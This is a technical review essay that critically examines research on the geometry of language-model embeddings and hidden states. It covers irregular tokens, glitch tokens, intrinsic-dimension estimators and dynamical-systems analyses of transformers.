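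There is no reason to think that token embeddings resemble a dogbone space, and the lemma holds for a change in local dimension, the irregularity with the best evidence. Dimensions add in a product. If T has dimension 2 near one token and 1 near another, then X × T has dimension dim X + 2 in one place and dim X + 1 in another, so it is not a manifold. This result is stronger than the one Robinson and colleagues state because it applies at every prompt length. With 1,024 tokens, the local dimension of T^w would range from 1,024 to 2,048. Crossings also persist, because multiplying two crossing lines by a line gives two crossing planes.

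Cusps and sharp bends can also make a token fail the test, but one can straighten a curve with a cusp without cutting or gluing it, so topologically it is an ordinary line. Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 are about topology, so they don't apply to such tokens. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection gives no evidence about the type of singularity, so nobody knows how many of the irregular tokens the rest of the argument covers.

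Lemma 1 also leaves open whether context resolves an ambiguous word in the usual sense, where the attention layers change the word's hidden state according to the words around it. This is because T^w contains only the token embeddings before any layer has acted on them. Theorem 2 addresses what the layers do.

### What Theorem 2 requires

Suppose that T lies inside a smooth manifold Z of dimension d, that the context window holds w tokens, that token embeddings have ℓ coordinates, and that someone records m tokens of output. Theorem 2 has two conditions:

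m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w

If both hold, a "generic" transformer produces a topological embedding of T^w in the output. This map is continuous, sends different prompts to different outputs, and has a continuous inverse. It can stretch or bend T^w but cannot tear it or glue parts together, so a crossing in the input remains a crossing in the output.

The first condition comes from counting dimensions. A closed loop drawn at random in the plane usually crosses itself, but in three dimensions a tiny change to the loop removes any crossing. More generally, a tiny change is enough to make a smooth map from a compact n-dimensional manifold one-to-one if the target has more than 2n dimensions. Here the prompts have up to wd dimensions, and the target has mℓ, because there are m output tokens with ℓ coordinates each.

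For Mistral7B, w = 4,096, ℓ = 4,096 and the small-radius estimate of d is 48, so the threshold 2wd/ℓ is 96 and 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT2, w = 1,024, ℓ = 768 and d = 389, so the threshold is 1,037.3 and the model would need 1,038 output tokens, more than its window allows. The window size cancels out, and some m satisfies both conditions exactly when d is less than ℓ/2. GPT2's estimate of 389 is slightly above its limit of 384. With the larger-radius estimate of 14, GPT2 needs only 38 output tokens, which fits in the window. When the conditions fail, nothing follows from the theorem either way.

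These values of d are medians over tokens, but Z has to contain every token. In Mistral7B, a quarter of the small-radius estimates are 220 or more. A smooth manifold that contains a singular set also generally needs more dimensions than the set has. For example, a figure of eight has dimension 1, but a smooth manifold containing it needs at least 2. Robinson, Dey and Kushner allowed for this by doubling their estimate for Llemma-7B. Mistral7B has a wide margin, since any d below 2,048 will do, but GPT2 has no margin on the small-radius estimate.

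Theorem 2 also relies on Robinson, Dey and Kushner's theorem about recovering the geometry of tokens from a model's answers. In that theorem, only the last token of the prompt varies. Robinson and colleagues write that extending it to whole prompts is easy but do not spell out how. The theorem also assumes that the model feeds its output vector back in as the next input, whereas a real language model draws a token and feeds back that token's embedding. If the model always picks the most probable token, its text stays constant over small regions of the embedding space and changes abruptly at their boundaries, so the text alone cannot be a topological embedding of a continuous set.

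### Is a trained transformer generic?

A property is generic here if it holds on a residual set, which is the intersection of countably many open and dense sets of functions. A set is dense if an arbitrarily small change can bring any function into it, and open if a small enough change to a function in the set cannot take it out.

However, these changes range over all smooth functions, and most of the resulting functions are not transformers. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, so the set of functions it can compute has at most 124 million dimensions, inside an infinite-dimensional space. By the same definition, the smooth functions that no transformer of this size can compute are also generic, so a property can be generic and still fail for every transformer.

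Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. Their theorem is more suitable because it concerns random parameters instead of arbitrary functions. It holds when the initial parameters come from any distribution with a density, and after any finite number of gradient descent steps of size less than 1. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the theorem's conditions hold for GPT-2. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to output probabilities.

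On a finite set of prompts, every one-to-one map is a topological embedding, so the conclusion of Theorem 2 holds for real prompts even where the theorem's conditions fail. But a finite set has no crossings to preserve, and the guarantee is the same for regular and irregular tokens.

Robinson and colleagues add on their conference poster that fine-tuning does not resolve the instabilities, citing Theorem 2. But the theorem takes T as given, and fine-tuning can change T by changing the embedding table.

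### From preserved differences to unstable answers

Even if Theorem 2 applied in full, it would show only that differences between prompts survive, whereas instability means that small differences grow. Multiplying every coordinate by 0.001 is a topological embedding, so it preserves the crossing in a figure of eight, but it shrinks every distance a thousandfold. Distances can also grow without a singularity, as they do when every coordinate of a circle is multiplied by 1,000. Robinson, Dey and Kushner interpret their theorem as showing that "tokens that are near each other result in similar responses", which is closer to stability.

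Distances inside real models tend to grow with depth. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts and found that the smallest distance between two last-token states in Phi-4-mini-instruct rose from 0.014 at the first layer to 9.02 at the last. But the closest pair may differ from layer to layer, and a general increase in the length of hidden states would also raise the smallest distance. The researchers also did not separate prompts with irregular tokens from the rest.

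A more basic problem with step 4 is that a token's irregularity depends on where the other tokens are, while the model's response to a prompt depends only on the embeddings of the tokens in it. The token "monitor", for example, is irregular in Mistral7B. Moving its neighbours' embeddings until its surroundings were flat would not change the next-token probabilities for any prompt that contains "monitor" and none of the moved tokens. (This works for Mistral7B because it computes its output scores with a separate matrix. GPT2 uses the embedding table for both input and output.) So irregularity cannot by itself make the answer to such a prompt unstable.

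Even if a token's irregularity doesn't itself make a model's answers unstable, it could be a symptom of something that does. If a token's near neighbours have unrelated meanings, as Jakubowski and colleagues propose for words like "mole", training may push the network to produce very different outputs for nearby embeddings, which would require large derivatives there. This seems the most plausible link between irregular tokens and prompt sensitivity, but it is a hypothesis about training, and neither Lemma 1 nor Theorem 2 supports it.

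Robinson and colleagues also argue that high curvature near a token makes interpolation and extrapolation unstable. In ordinary use, though, a language model receives only embeddings from its table, never points between them. The researchers expect irregular tokens to produce highly variable answers when someone repeats the same query. But repeating a query gives the model the same embeddings, so apart from rounding, the answers vary only because the model draws tokens at random. How much they vary depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens.

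Their paper reports no experiment comparing answers to prompts with and without irregular tokens, and leaves this to future work. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The poster makes a weaker claim than the abstract, saying only that irregular tokens "may" result in instabilities.

### Glitch tokens

The closest behavioural evidence comes from glitch tokens, vocabulary items that make a model behave strangely, for example by failing to repeat a word. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to them in 2023 on the web forum LessWrong. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *GlitchProber* (2024) mentions the later discovery of tokens that produce different responses to repeated requests. Robinson and colleagues predict this behaviour for irregular tokens.

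Their poster suggests that irregular tokens may explain glitch tokens. The published lists offer little support for this. *GlitchProber* names "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "petertodd" as tokens that cause trouble in models like GPT-2, but neither is among GPT-2's 68 irregular tokens, which include ordinary words such as "efficient" and "playground".

Another, simpler explanation is that the model was barely trained on some tokens, which can cause trouble whether or not the embedding space around them is smooth. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), glitch tokens typically result from training problems, such as appearing too rarely in the training data, and often have unusually short embeddings or atypical positions. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that they cluster in the embedding space and used this to detect them.

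Glitch tokens remain a problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of tokens. This is a broad definition of a glitch token, and for more than a quarter of these tokens in some models, the model failed only the counting task. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. The Opus 5 report is doubtful, because *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes the model's odd replies to an unfinished prompt ("see the below") and does not identify a faulty token.

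Glitch tokens are so common under this definition that we should expect some overlap with irregular tokens by chance. In a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, 6,240 of 32,000 tokens were glitch tokens. At that rate, about 8 of Mistral-7B's 40 irregular tokens would be glitch tokens even if irregularity and glitches were unrelated. Evidence of a connection would therefore require clearly more than 8.

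Tang and colleagues then replaced each glitch token in the model's input with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same string. Average accuracy on inputs containing glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8% across five models and three tasks: answering questions about a named entity, copying text and completing identifiers in code. They chose each replacement because it did well on separate test prompts, which accounts for part of the gain.

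Splitting tokens does not usually help. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split text at random into smaller tokens and tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. On average, the models kept 73% to 93% of their original performance. The gain in *GlitchPatch* is therefore good evidence that a single entry in the embedding table can spoil an answer.

It is weaker evidence for step 4, because Tang and colleagues selected tokens by behaviour rather than geometry. They also measured accuracy, and low accuracy doesn't establish instability because a model can be consistently wrong. The effect also seems fairly local. Replacing a glitch token changed accuracy on questions about neighbouring normal tokens by at most 0.2 percentage points, although it made the next 32 tokens of text 3.8% more predictable on average.

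Anomalous tokens can even make the similarity between sentences vary less from pair to pair. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) tested models that turn a whole sentence into one vector, repeatedly adding a token such as "lucrarea" to one sentence of each pair. This moved the similarity of the two vectors towards a typical value for that model, whether the original sentences were alike or unlike.

### A direct test

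A direct test would use prompts that are as similar as possible except that only one contains an irregular token. For example, "laughable" is irregular in GPT2 and "ridiculous" is not. One could start with "The excuse was laughable" and "The excuse was ridiculous", make the same small edits to the rest of both prompts, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change for each.

A difference between these two prompts would prove little, because "laughable" is also the rarer word. The test therefore needs a second pair, such as "dreadful" and "terrible", in which one word is rarer but neither is irregular. If step 4 is correct, the gap in stability will on average be larger in pairs where the rarer word is irregular. The two pairs should match in frequency, embedding length and whether the tokens can only begin a word, since many irregular tokens can only begin a word. *When Meaning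 Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) uses manual review, rules about syntax and a minimum similarity between sentence vectors to check that rewording preserves meaning.

A variant closer to *GlitchPatch* would keep the text fixed and split "laughable" into smaller tokens, and split regular words the same way as a control. This is risky in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters, base models produced mostly misspelled text. GPT2 and Pythia6.9B are both base models, so the variant would suit instruction-tuned models better, though their embedding tables would first need a new search for irregular tokens.

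The small number of irregular tokens limits what such a test can detect. With one matched comparison for each irregular token, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about a third of a standard deviation for GPT2, which has 68 such tokens, and about half a standard deviation for Llemma7B, which has 33. If the published p-values are uncorrected, around 50 of GPT2's 68 could be false positives, which would shrink the measured difference to roughly a quarter of any real effect. A better test would be to rank all tokens by p-value and check whether stability falls steadily as the evidence of irregularity grows.

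An initial check may not need new queries, because Robinson, Dey and Kushner have already estimated the highest probabilities in Llemma-7B's responses to each of its tokens. If irregular tokens make answers to repeated queries more variable, these probabilities should be lower for the model's 33 irregular tokens than for regular tokens of similar frequency.

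## Measuring the dimension of activations layer by layer

Even if the token embeddings do not lie on a manifold, the hidden states might, which is claim (c). Researchers often look for evidence of this by running thousands of texts through a model, collecting the hidden states at each layer, and estimating their dimension, the number of independent directions in which the points extend. The estimate typically rises in the early layers and falls later, and some interpret the rise as the stage at which the model extracts a text's meaning. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the true dimension cannot rise.

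### Dimension from ratios of distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced TwoNN, a widely used estimator that needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points around a given one are evenly spread, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r₂/μ fills a fraction μ^(−d) of that ball, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), however dense the points are. The average of log(r₂/r₁) is then 1/d, which gives an estimate from n points with ratios μ₁, …, μₙ:

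d ≈ n / (log μ₁ + … + log μₙ)

Suppose four points have ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Their logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.405 and 0.693, which add up to 1.376, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.376, or about 2.9.

Multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the estimate, but adding the same amount to every distance raises it. If r₁ is 1 for all four points, adding 1 to each distance reduces the ratios to 1.05, 1.1, 1.25 and 1.5, and the estimate becomes 5.2.

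The maximum likelihood estimator applies the same reasoning to more neighbours of each point. A third estimator, Gride, compares each point's distances to its 2k-th and k-th nearest neighbours, so the user can set the scale by choosing k. These estimators do poorly in high dimensions. When Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, TwoNN and maximum likelihood both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased.

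### The rise and fall

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks that classify photographs. In two families of networks, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20% to 40% of the way through the layers, then fell to around ten at the output. In an untrained network, it stayed nearly constant across layers. Networks with lower estimates in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images.

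In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in five language models with 32 layers each. They used extracts of 20 words, in batches of 10,000, and recorded only the hidden state at the last token, because only that position has access to the whole extract. In four models the Gride estimate was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, and in the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was high from about layer 17 to 23.

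Cheng and colleagues interpret this peak as a phase of abstraction. Shuffling the words nearly removes the peak, and in Pythia-6.9B it grows during training. They also trained small classifiers on each layer's hidden states. As the dimension rose, the classifiers became less accurate at identifying a sentence's length or the words it contained. Within the peak, they reached or came close to their highest accuracy at detecting swapped or out-of-place words.

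This is good evidence that something changes in these layers, but weaker evidence that high dimension causes the change. The classifiers remain accurate after the estimate falls, so the later layers retain the information without the high dimension. Models whose peak starts earlier also predict text better, but the rank correlation of 0.65 is based on only 15 combinations of model and text collection. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments to establish a causal link.

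### Why the true dimension cannot rise

A function is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Let P(x, r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. Schulte and Rügamer define the dimension at x as

d(x) = limit of log P(x, r) / log r as r → 0

The dimension at x is the limit of the slope of the count curve used for token embeddings as the radius goes to zero. A function f with Lipschitz constant L sends every point within r of x to a point within Lr of f(x). The ball of radius Lr around f(x) therefore has a probability of at least P(x, r), the probability of the ball of radius r around x. The factor L doesn't affect the limit, because log L is constant while log r goes to minus infinity. The dimension at f(x) is therefore at most the dimension at x.

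Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz. Attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, which is enough for prompts of limited length. Schulte and Rügamer list the selection of top-scoring experts as an exception. The conclusion still holds there, because the function is Lipschitz for each fixed choice of experts and a finite union of pieces has no higher dimension than its highest-dimensional piece.

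Ansuini and colleagues measured whole layers of image networks. Each layer is a function of the one before, so the rise they found in estimated dimension cannot be a rise in true dimension. A constant bias in the estimator cannot explain the rise either, because it would preserve the direction of change.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how the estimated dimension can rise between layers when the true dimension has not changed. For example, if 100 points are placed at random in a rectangle 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbours are typically several units apart along the length. The width hardly affects the distances between them, so TwoNN gives an estimate of about 1. If a layer then shrinks the length by a factor of 1,000, the rectangle becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 both before and after.

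Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They added a random amount of brightness to each image in a set of handwritten digits, which stretched the data in one direction and lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to 3. The estimate rose and then fell across the layers of a network trained on the altered images, but there was no initial rise in a network trained on the originals. They suggest that the early layers of image networks remove dominant but irrelevant variation, such as differences in brightness. This explanation is compatible with the theorem, provided that "dimension" means the dimension detectable at the spacing between sampled points.

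### Information from other positions

Schulte and Rügamer also ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia articles through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Like Cheng and colleagues, they used the hidden state at the last position. The Gride estimates rose in the early layers, which they describe as a violation of their theorem.

The theorem's assumptions hold only for the hidden states at all positions taken together, not for the last position alone. Schulte and Rügamer explain that the hidden state at the last position also depends on the previous layer's states at all earlier positions. It is therefore not a function of the previous layer's last-position state alone.

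For example, suppose the two tokens in a prompt have states a and b, which vary independently between 0 and 1. The last position starts at (b, 0), which traces a line segment as b varies. Attention then adds a in the second coordinate, and the new state (b, a) fills a square. The dimension at the last position rises from 1 to 2, although the pair of states has dimension 2 both before and after attention.

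Schulte and Rügamer's tests on vision transformers show the problem even more clearly. They measured a special token that starts as the same vector for every image, so its initial dimension is zero. If the theorem applied to this token alone, its dimension would have to stay at zero in every layer, even when the input images vary continuously.

In a language model, the true dimension at the last position could rise as high as the dimension of the whole prompt. If each of 20 tokens came independently from a 10-dimensional surface, this limit would be 200. A proper test would join the hidden states at all 20 positions into one vector of 81,920 numbers and estimate the dimension of those vectors at each layer. Any rise in that estimate would have to be an artefact.

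### Growing distances and the spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer's measurements are informative even though the theorem does not apply to them. In all three language models, hidden states from different prompts move apart with depth. In the early layers, the distance to the nearest neighbour grows by about as much as the distance to the 64th. This brings the ratios between neighbour distances closer to 1 and raises the dimension estimate, as in the example of adding 1 to every distance. In later layers, the more distant neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimate falls a little.

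Schulte and Rügamer first rule out two possible causes. The hidden states have 4,096 coordinates at every layer, so the size of the space cannot be responsible, and the average angle between hidden states from different prompts hardly changes. The hidden states do get longer, and they consider this expansion the likely cause. But lengthening every hidden state by the same factor would leave all the ratios between distances unchanged. The expansion can raise the estimate only if it increases the distances between close neighbours by a larger factor than those between distant ones, which still needs explaining.

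Their other proposal is that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread across linear directions. They measure this with the von Neumann entropy

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. With two equal shares, S is 0.69, and with shares of 99% and 1% it is 0.06. A Lipschitz function can raise this entropy, as shrinking the long side of the rectangle does. In all three models, the entropy rises and falls much as the dimension estimates do.

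The spread of variance cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimates also depend on other structure in the data. Ansuini and colleagues created artificial data with the same variances and correlations as the last hidden layer of the image network VGG-16, but with no other structure. The entropy depends only on variances and correlations, so it would be the same for both datasets, yet the TwoNN estimate was about a hundred times higher for the artificial data. The entropy may still account for much of the change from layer to layer.

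### When the true dimension is zero

Schulte and Rügamer's second argument does cover the last position. There are only countably many prompts, even with no limit on their length, so every hidden state that occurs has some positive probability c. P(x, r) is at least c however small r becomes. Therefore log P(x, r) / log r tends to zero as r shrinks, and the true dimension is zero at every layer.

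This is correct, but it is equally true of shuffled text and untrained models, so it cannot explain why their estimates differ from those for ordinary text in a trained model. It would also apply to digital images, which have finitely many pixel values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because the light that a camera records varies continuously, whereas there is no meaningful path between two words. That is a reasonable argument for treating images, but not text, as continuous. However, the estimators use far too few samples in either case to approach the limit where finiteness matters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, and these studies sample 10,000.

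Facco and colleagues had already argued that the limiting dimension can be irrelevant. A molecule with N atoms can move in 3N directions, but forces between the atoms prevent all but tiny movements in most of them. A useful estimate should count only the directions in which the molecule moves noticeably. To find these, Facco and colleagues vary the scale and look for a range over which the estimate stays constant. They tried this on 50,000 points from a flat plane with slight noise in 20 directions. Samples of around 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, and larger samples gave higher estimates because their points were close enough together for the noise to matter. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* applies TwoNN to protein sequences, which, like text, are strings from a finite alphabet.

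The dimension at a chosen scale can be meaningful even when the limiting dimension is zero. Researchers can use it to compare layers, models or types of text, as Cheng and colleagues do. They chose k by looking for a range where the estimated dimension stayed constant, usually near k = 32, and found that halving or doubling k made little difference.

In high dimensions, though, this check covers a very narrow range of distances. On a 20-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours grows with the 20th power of the radius. Varying k from 16 to 64 uses the 16th to the 128th neighbours, and the 128th is only 11% further away than the 16th. An estimate that stays constant over such a short range is weak evidence of a surface.

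Methods that need tangent spaces face a harder problem, because a tangent space is defined in the limit of zero distance. At a fixed scale, the best substitute is a flat surface fitted to a point's neighbours, and in high dimensions those neighbours are not close. If 10,000 points evenly fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius R, the one nearest the centre is typically about 0.6R away. On a curved surface of reach R, a point at that distance could be 0.18R from the tangent plane, or 30% of the distance. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour would take about a million times as much data. Using tangent directions therefore requires assuming that the surface stays smooth at distances far smaller than those at which its dimension has been measured.

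### The Latent Semantic Manifolds framework

Mabrok assumes that all the hidden states at each layer lie on a single manifold with geodesics, curvature and a measure of distance based on the model's output probabilities. This manifold divides into regions according to which token has the highest score.

Mabrok defines each layer as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, from one layer's manifold to the next. A diffeomorphism preserves dimension, so this definition conflicts with the measurements for GPT-2. The maximum likelihood estimate of dimension falls from 23.1 at its peak to 11.2 at the last layer, and Mabrok interprets this fall as a real contraction of the manifold. Attention is also a problem for the definition, because a layer's output at one position depends on the hidden states at other positions too.

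The evidence comes from about 1,800 hidden states per layer in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The peak TwoNN estimates are between 19 and 22, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. These estimates support the claim that few directions matter at the scale of the sample, but a union of crossing surfaces could produce similar numbers.

The curvature test fits a flat subspace to each point's neighbours and measures how much variance is left over. The leftover share is tiny, around 0.00001, but this does not establish smoothness. Two planes that cross along a line fit inside a three-dimensional subspace with nothing left over, although their union is not a manifold.

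Mabrok presents a third result as confirmation of a theorem about the manifold. The margin of a hidden state is the difference between its two highest token scores. The theorem predicts that, for small ε, the share of the manifold's volume with a margin below ε is proportional to ε. Mabrok measures the share of hidden states instead of the share of volume, and finds that it is roughly proportional to ε in all six models.

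However, almost any quantity that varies continuously and can come close to zero behaves this way, whether or not the hidden states lie on a manifold. For example, GPT-2's median margin is 0.487, and 5% of its margins are below 0.041. An exponential distribution with the same median has 5.7% of its values below 0.041.

Mabrok also proposes testing the framework by checking whether the estimated dimension changes significantly with the radius of the neighbourhood. If it does, the hidden states do not lie on a single well-defined manifold. The paper does not report this test. Its peak maximum likelihood estimates, which use more neighbours than TwoNN, are 20% to 39% higher than its TwoNN estimates. Mabrok attributes the gap to a known bias of the maximum likelihood method, but a dimension that changes with scale could also produce it.

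## Treating a language model as a dynamical system

Dynamical methods study how one hidden state leads to the next, whereas dimension estimates treat hidden states as a static set of points. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. Researchers who describe a language model this way hope to explain its output through properties of the rule, such as where states settle and which small differences between states grow.

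### Fixed points in recurrent networks

The approach comes from research on recurrent neural networks, which apply the same function F to their state at every step. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed that one can often work out what a trained recurrent network does from its fixed points, the states x where F(x) = x. The method is to search for these points and calculate the Jacobian of F at each one. If the state is displaced slightly from a fixed point along an eigenvector of the Jacobian, each step multiplies the displacement by approximately the corresponding eigenvalue. The displacement grows if the eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value and shrinks if it is smaller.

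Take a network with two units, x and y, and the update rule

new x = tanh(0.9x + 0.6y)

new y = tanh(0.6x + 0.9y)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. The origin is a fixed point. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.3 along (1, −1), so near the origin each step should multiply the sum x + y by 1.5 and the difference x − y by 0.3. From the state (0.3, −0.1), this predicts a sum of 0.30 and a difference of 0.12. The network actually moves to (0.207, 0.090), with a sum of 0.297 and a difference of 0.117.

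The other two fixed points are (0.859, 0.859) and (−0.859, −0.859). Both have eigenvalues of 0.39 and 0.08, so nearby states move towards them. Every step preserves the sign of x + y, so the network ends at the first point if the sum starts positive and at the second if it starts negative. The network therefore stores one bit, the sign of the initial sum, and the three fixed points and their eigenvalues are enough to explain all of its behaviour.

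The method requires F to be smooth near the fixed points and to be the same at every step. The states need not lie on a manifold, although the analysis can reveal one. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35 and no tanh, the eigenvalues in the example become 1 and 0.3. Every point on the line x = y is then fixed, and the network can store a continuous quantity as a position along that line. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found dynamics of this kind in recurrent networks trained to classify text by sentiment.

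The two-unit network also shows that a tiny difference in starting state can have a large effect without chaos. The starting states (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart but on opposite sides of the line x + y = 0, so they lead to fixed points 2.43 apart. But near either fixed point, each step shrinks a small gap to 39% of its size or less. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore about −0.9 per step, whereas chaos requires a positive exponent.

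### Depth as time

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes two ways to give a transformer a time axis. A vertical trajectory follows one token's hidden state through the layers, while a horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's hidden state at a fixed layer as the model generates text.

If f(ℓ) stands for everything that layer ℓ adds to the residual stream, the vertical trajectory follows the rule

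h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(ℓ)(h(ℓ))

A residual layer adds f(h, t) to its input h, where t is the layer number. This has the same form as Euler's method for solving the differential equation dh/dt = f(h, t), which moves forward by a time Δt by adding Δt × f(h, t) to h. Each layer is therefore one step with Δt = 1. But Euler's method follows the true solution closely only when the steps are small. For example, the solutions of dh/dt = −1.5h shrink towards zero and never cross it, while a single Euler step of length 1 takes h to −0.5h, on the other side of zero. A stack of layers can likewise transform h in ways that no smooth flow can.

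In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) examined this trajectory in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text through the model and recorded the last token's hidden state before the attention part and before the feed-forward part of each of the 32 layers. This gave 64 snapshots per passage, each consisting of 4,096 numbers.

For most of the 4,096 coordinates, values in successive snapshots had a correlation above 0.8 across the passages, even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. This is weak evidence that the steps are small, because the correlation would still be 0.8 if a layer added an independent amount with a standard deviation three quarters as large as the coordinate's own. Fernando and Guitchounts also describe most coordinates' paths as not particularly smooth, with abrupt changes of direction between snapshots.

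When they plotted each coordinate against its rate of change from one snapshot to the next, the path made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They compare these loops to unstable periodic orbits, which are closed paths that nearby paths move away from. But any fluctuating quantity makes loops in such a plot, because it rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when the rate is negative. A more informative control would be a random series that fluctuates as quickly as the real one, with its rate of change calculated in the same way. Strictly, a periodic orbit also requires the same rule at every step, whereas each layer of Llama has its own weights.

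### What happens to a disturbed state

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the trajectory recovers from a disturbance. They replaced a hidden state while the model processed the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and followed the resulting trajectory. The replacements came from a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, on the plane containing the two directions in which hidden states vary most. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the trajectories tended to return towards the undisturbed one. Replacements at layer 0 led to highly variable paths that often ended far away, and those at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. In these results, the recovery occurs in the middle of the network, although the paper's abstract and discussion place it in the lower layers.

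The failure to recover at layer 31 means little, since the model has almost no computation left. The recovery in the middle layers is more interesting, but it has only been shown in two of 4,096 coordinates, and two states can approach each other in that plane while moving apart in other directions. The replacement states are also unusual, because they all have average values in the 4,094 directions outside the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes.

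In their next study, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), Fernando and Guitchounts used derivatives to examine much smaller changes. They calculated the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 passages. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives a matrix that describes how a small change at the first layer affects the last.

To measure how many directions matter in this matrix, they used its effective rank:

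effective rank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

Here pᵢ is the square of the matrix's i-th stretching factor, divided by the sum of all the squares. If the matrix stretches n directions equally and maps the rest to zero, the effective rank is n. In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. In OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training produces most of the concentration.

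Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from the first layer to the last. The measure does not support so strong a conclusion. A matrix that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves 99 others unchanged has an effective rank of about 20, although all 100 directions survive. The low figure does show that a small random change at the input mostly ends up along a few directions. This could produce the apparent recovery in the earlier experiment if most of the change occurs outside the plane or in directions that later layers suppress.

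They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations, and conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. But this percentage is no higher than chance would produce. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

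The main limitation of these Jacobians is that Fernando and Guitchounts calculated them with only one token in the context. Attention normally divides its weight among positions, but a single token always receives all of it. The calculation therefore leaves out how a change at one position spreads to others and how it alters the attention weights. The effective rank of 6.7 describes this simplified network, and these data do not show how much it would change for a full prompt.

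The vertical trajectory has practical uses. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) describes a detector that identifies the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from the hidden states each answer produces. On the science test ARC-Challenge, a detector that used only the changes between layers was correct on 62.2% of questions, while a simple classifier that used one hidden state from the middle of the network was correct on 68.6%. Combining the changes with limited information about the states improved accuracy on unfamiliar tests by up to 12% over using the changes alone. This fits the dynamical picture, in which the meaning of a movement depends on where it starts. But the detector only subtracts and classifies vectors, so its success does not require the layers to approximate a smooth flow.

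### Generation as time

Horizontal trajectories seem more natural, since a model applies the same weights for every token it writes. Several studies follow a model's hidden states through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses one state per token in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and tests whether a learned function can predict the final state without passing through the states in between. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses one state per sentence and covers about 40,000 steps between sentences in eight models. To make the dynamics easier to model, it projects the states onto 40 directions, which contain about half the variance. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that reasoning trajectories collapse onto low-dimensional manifolds in every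 model examined.

The newest hidden state is only part of the system's state, however, because the next token also depends on what attention retrieves from earlier positions, as Jaca and colleagues emphasise. A model can therefore pass through the same hidden state twice and continue differently each time, so its trajectory can cross itself. A low estimated dimension doesn't rule this out. Projecting the states onto 40 directions makes the problem worse, because it discards half of the variance, which may also affect what comes next.

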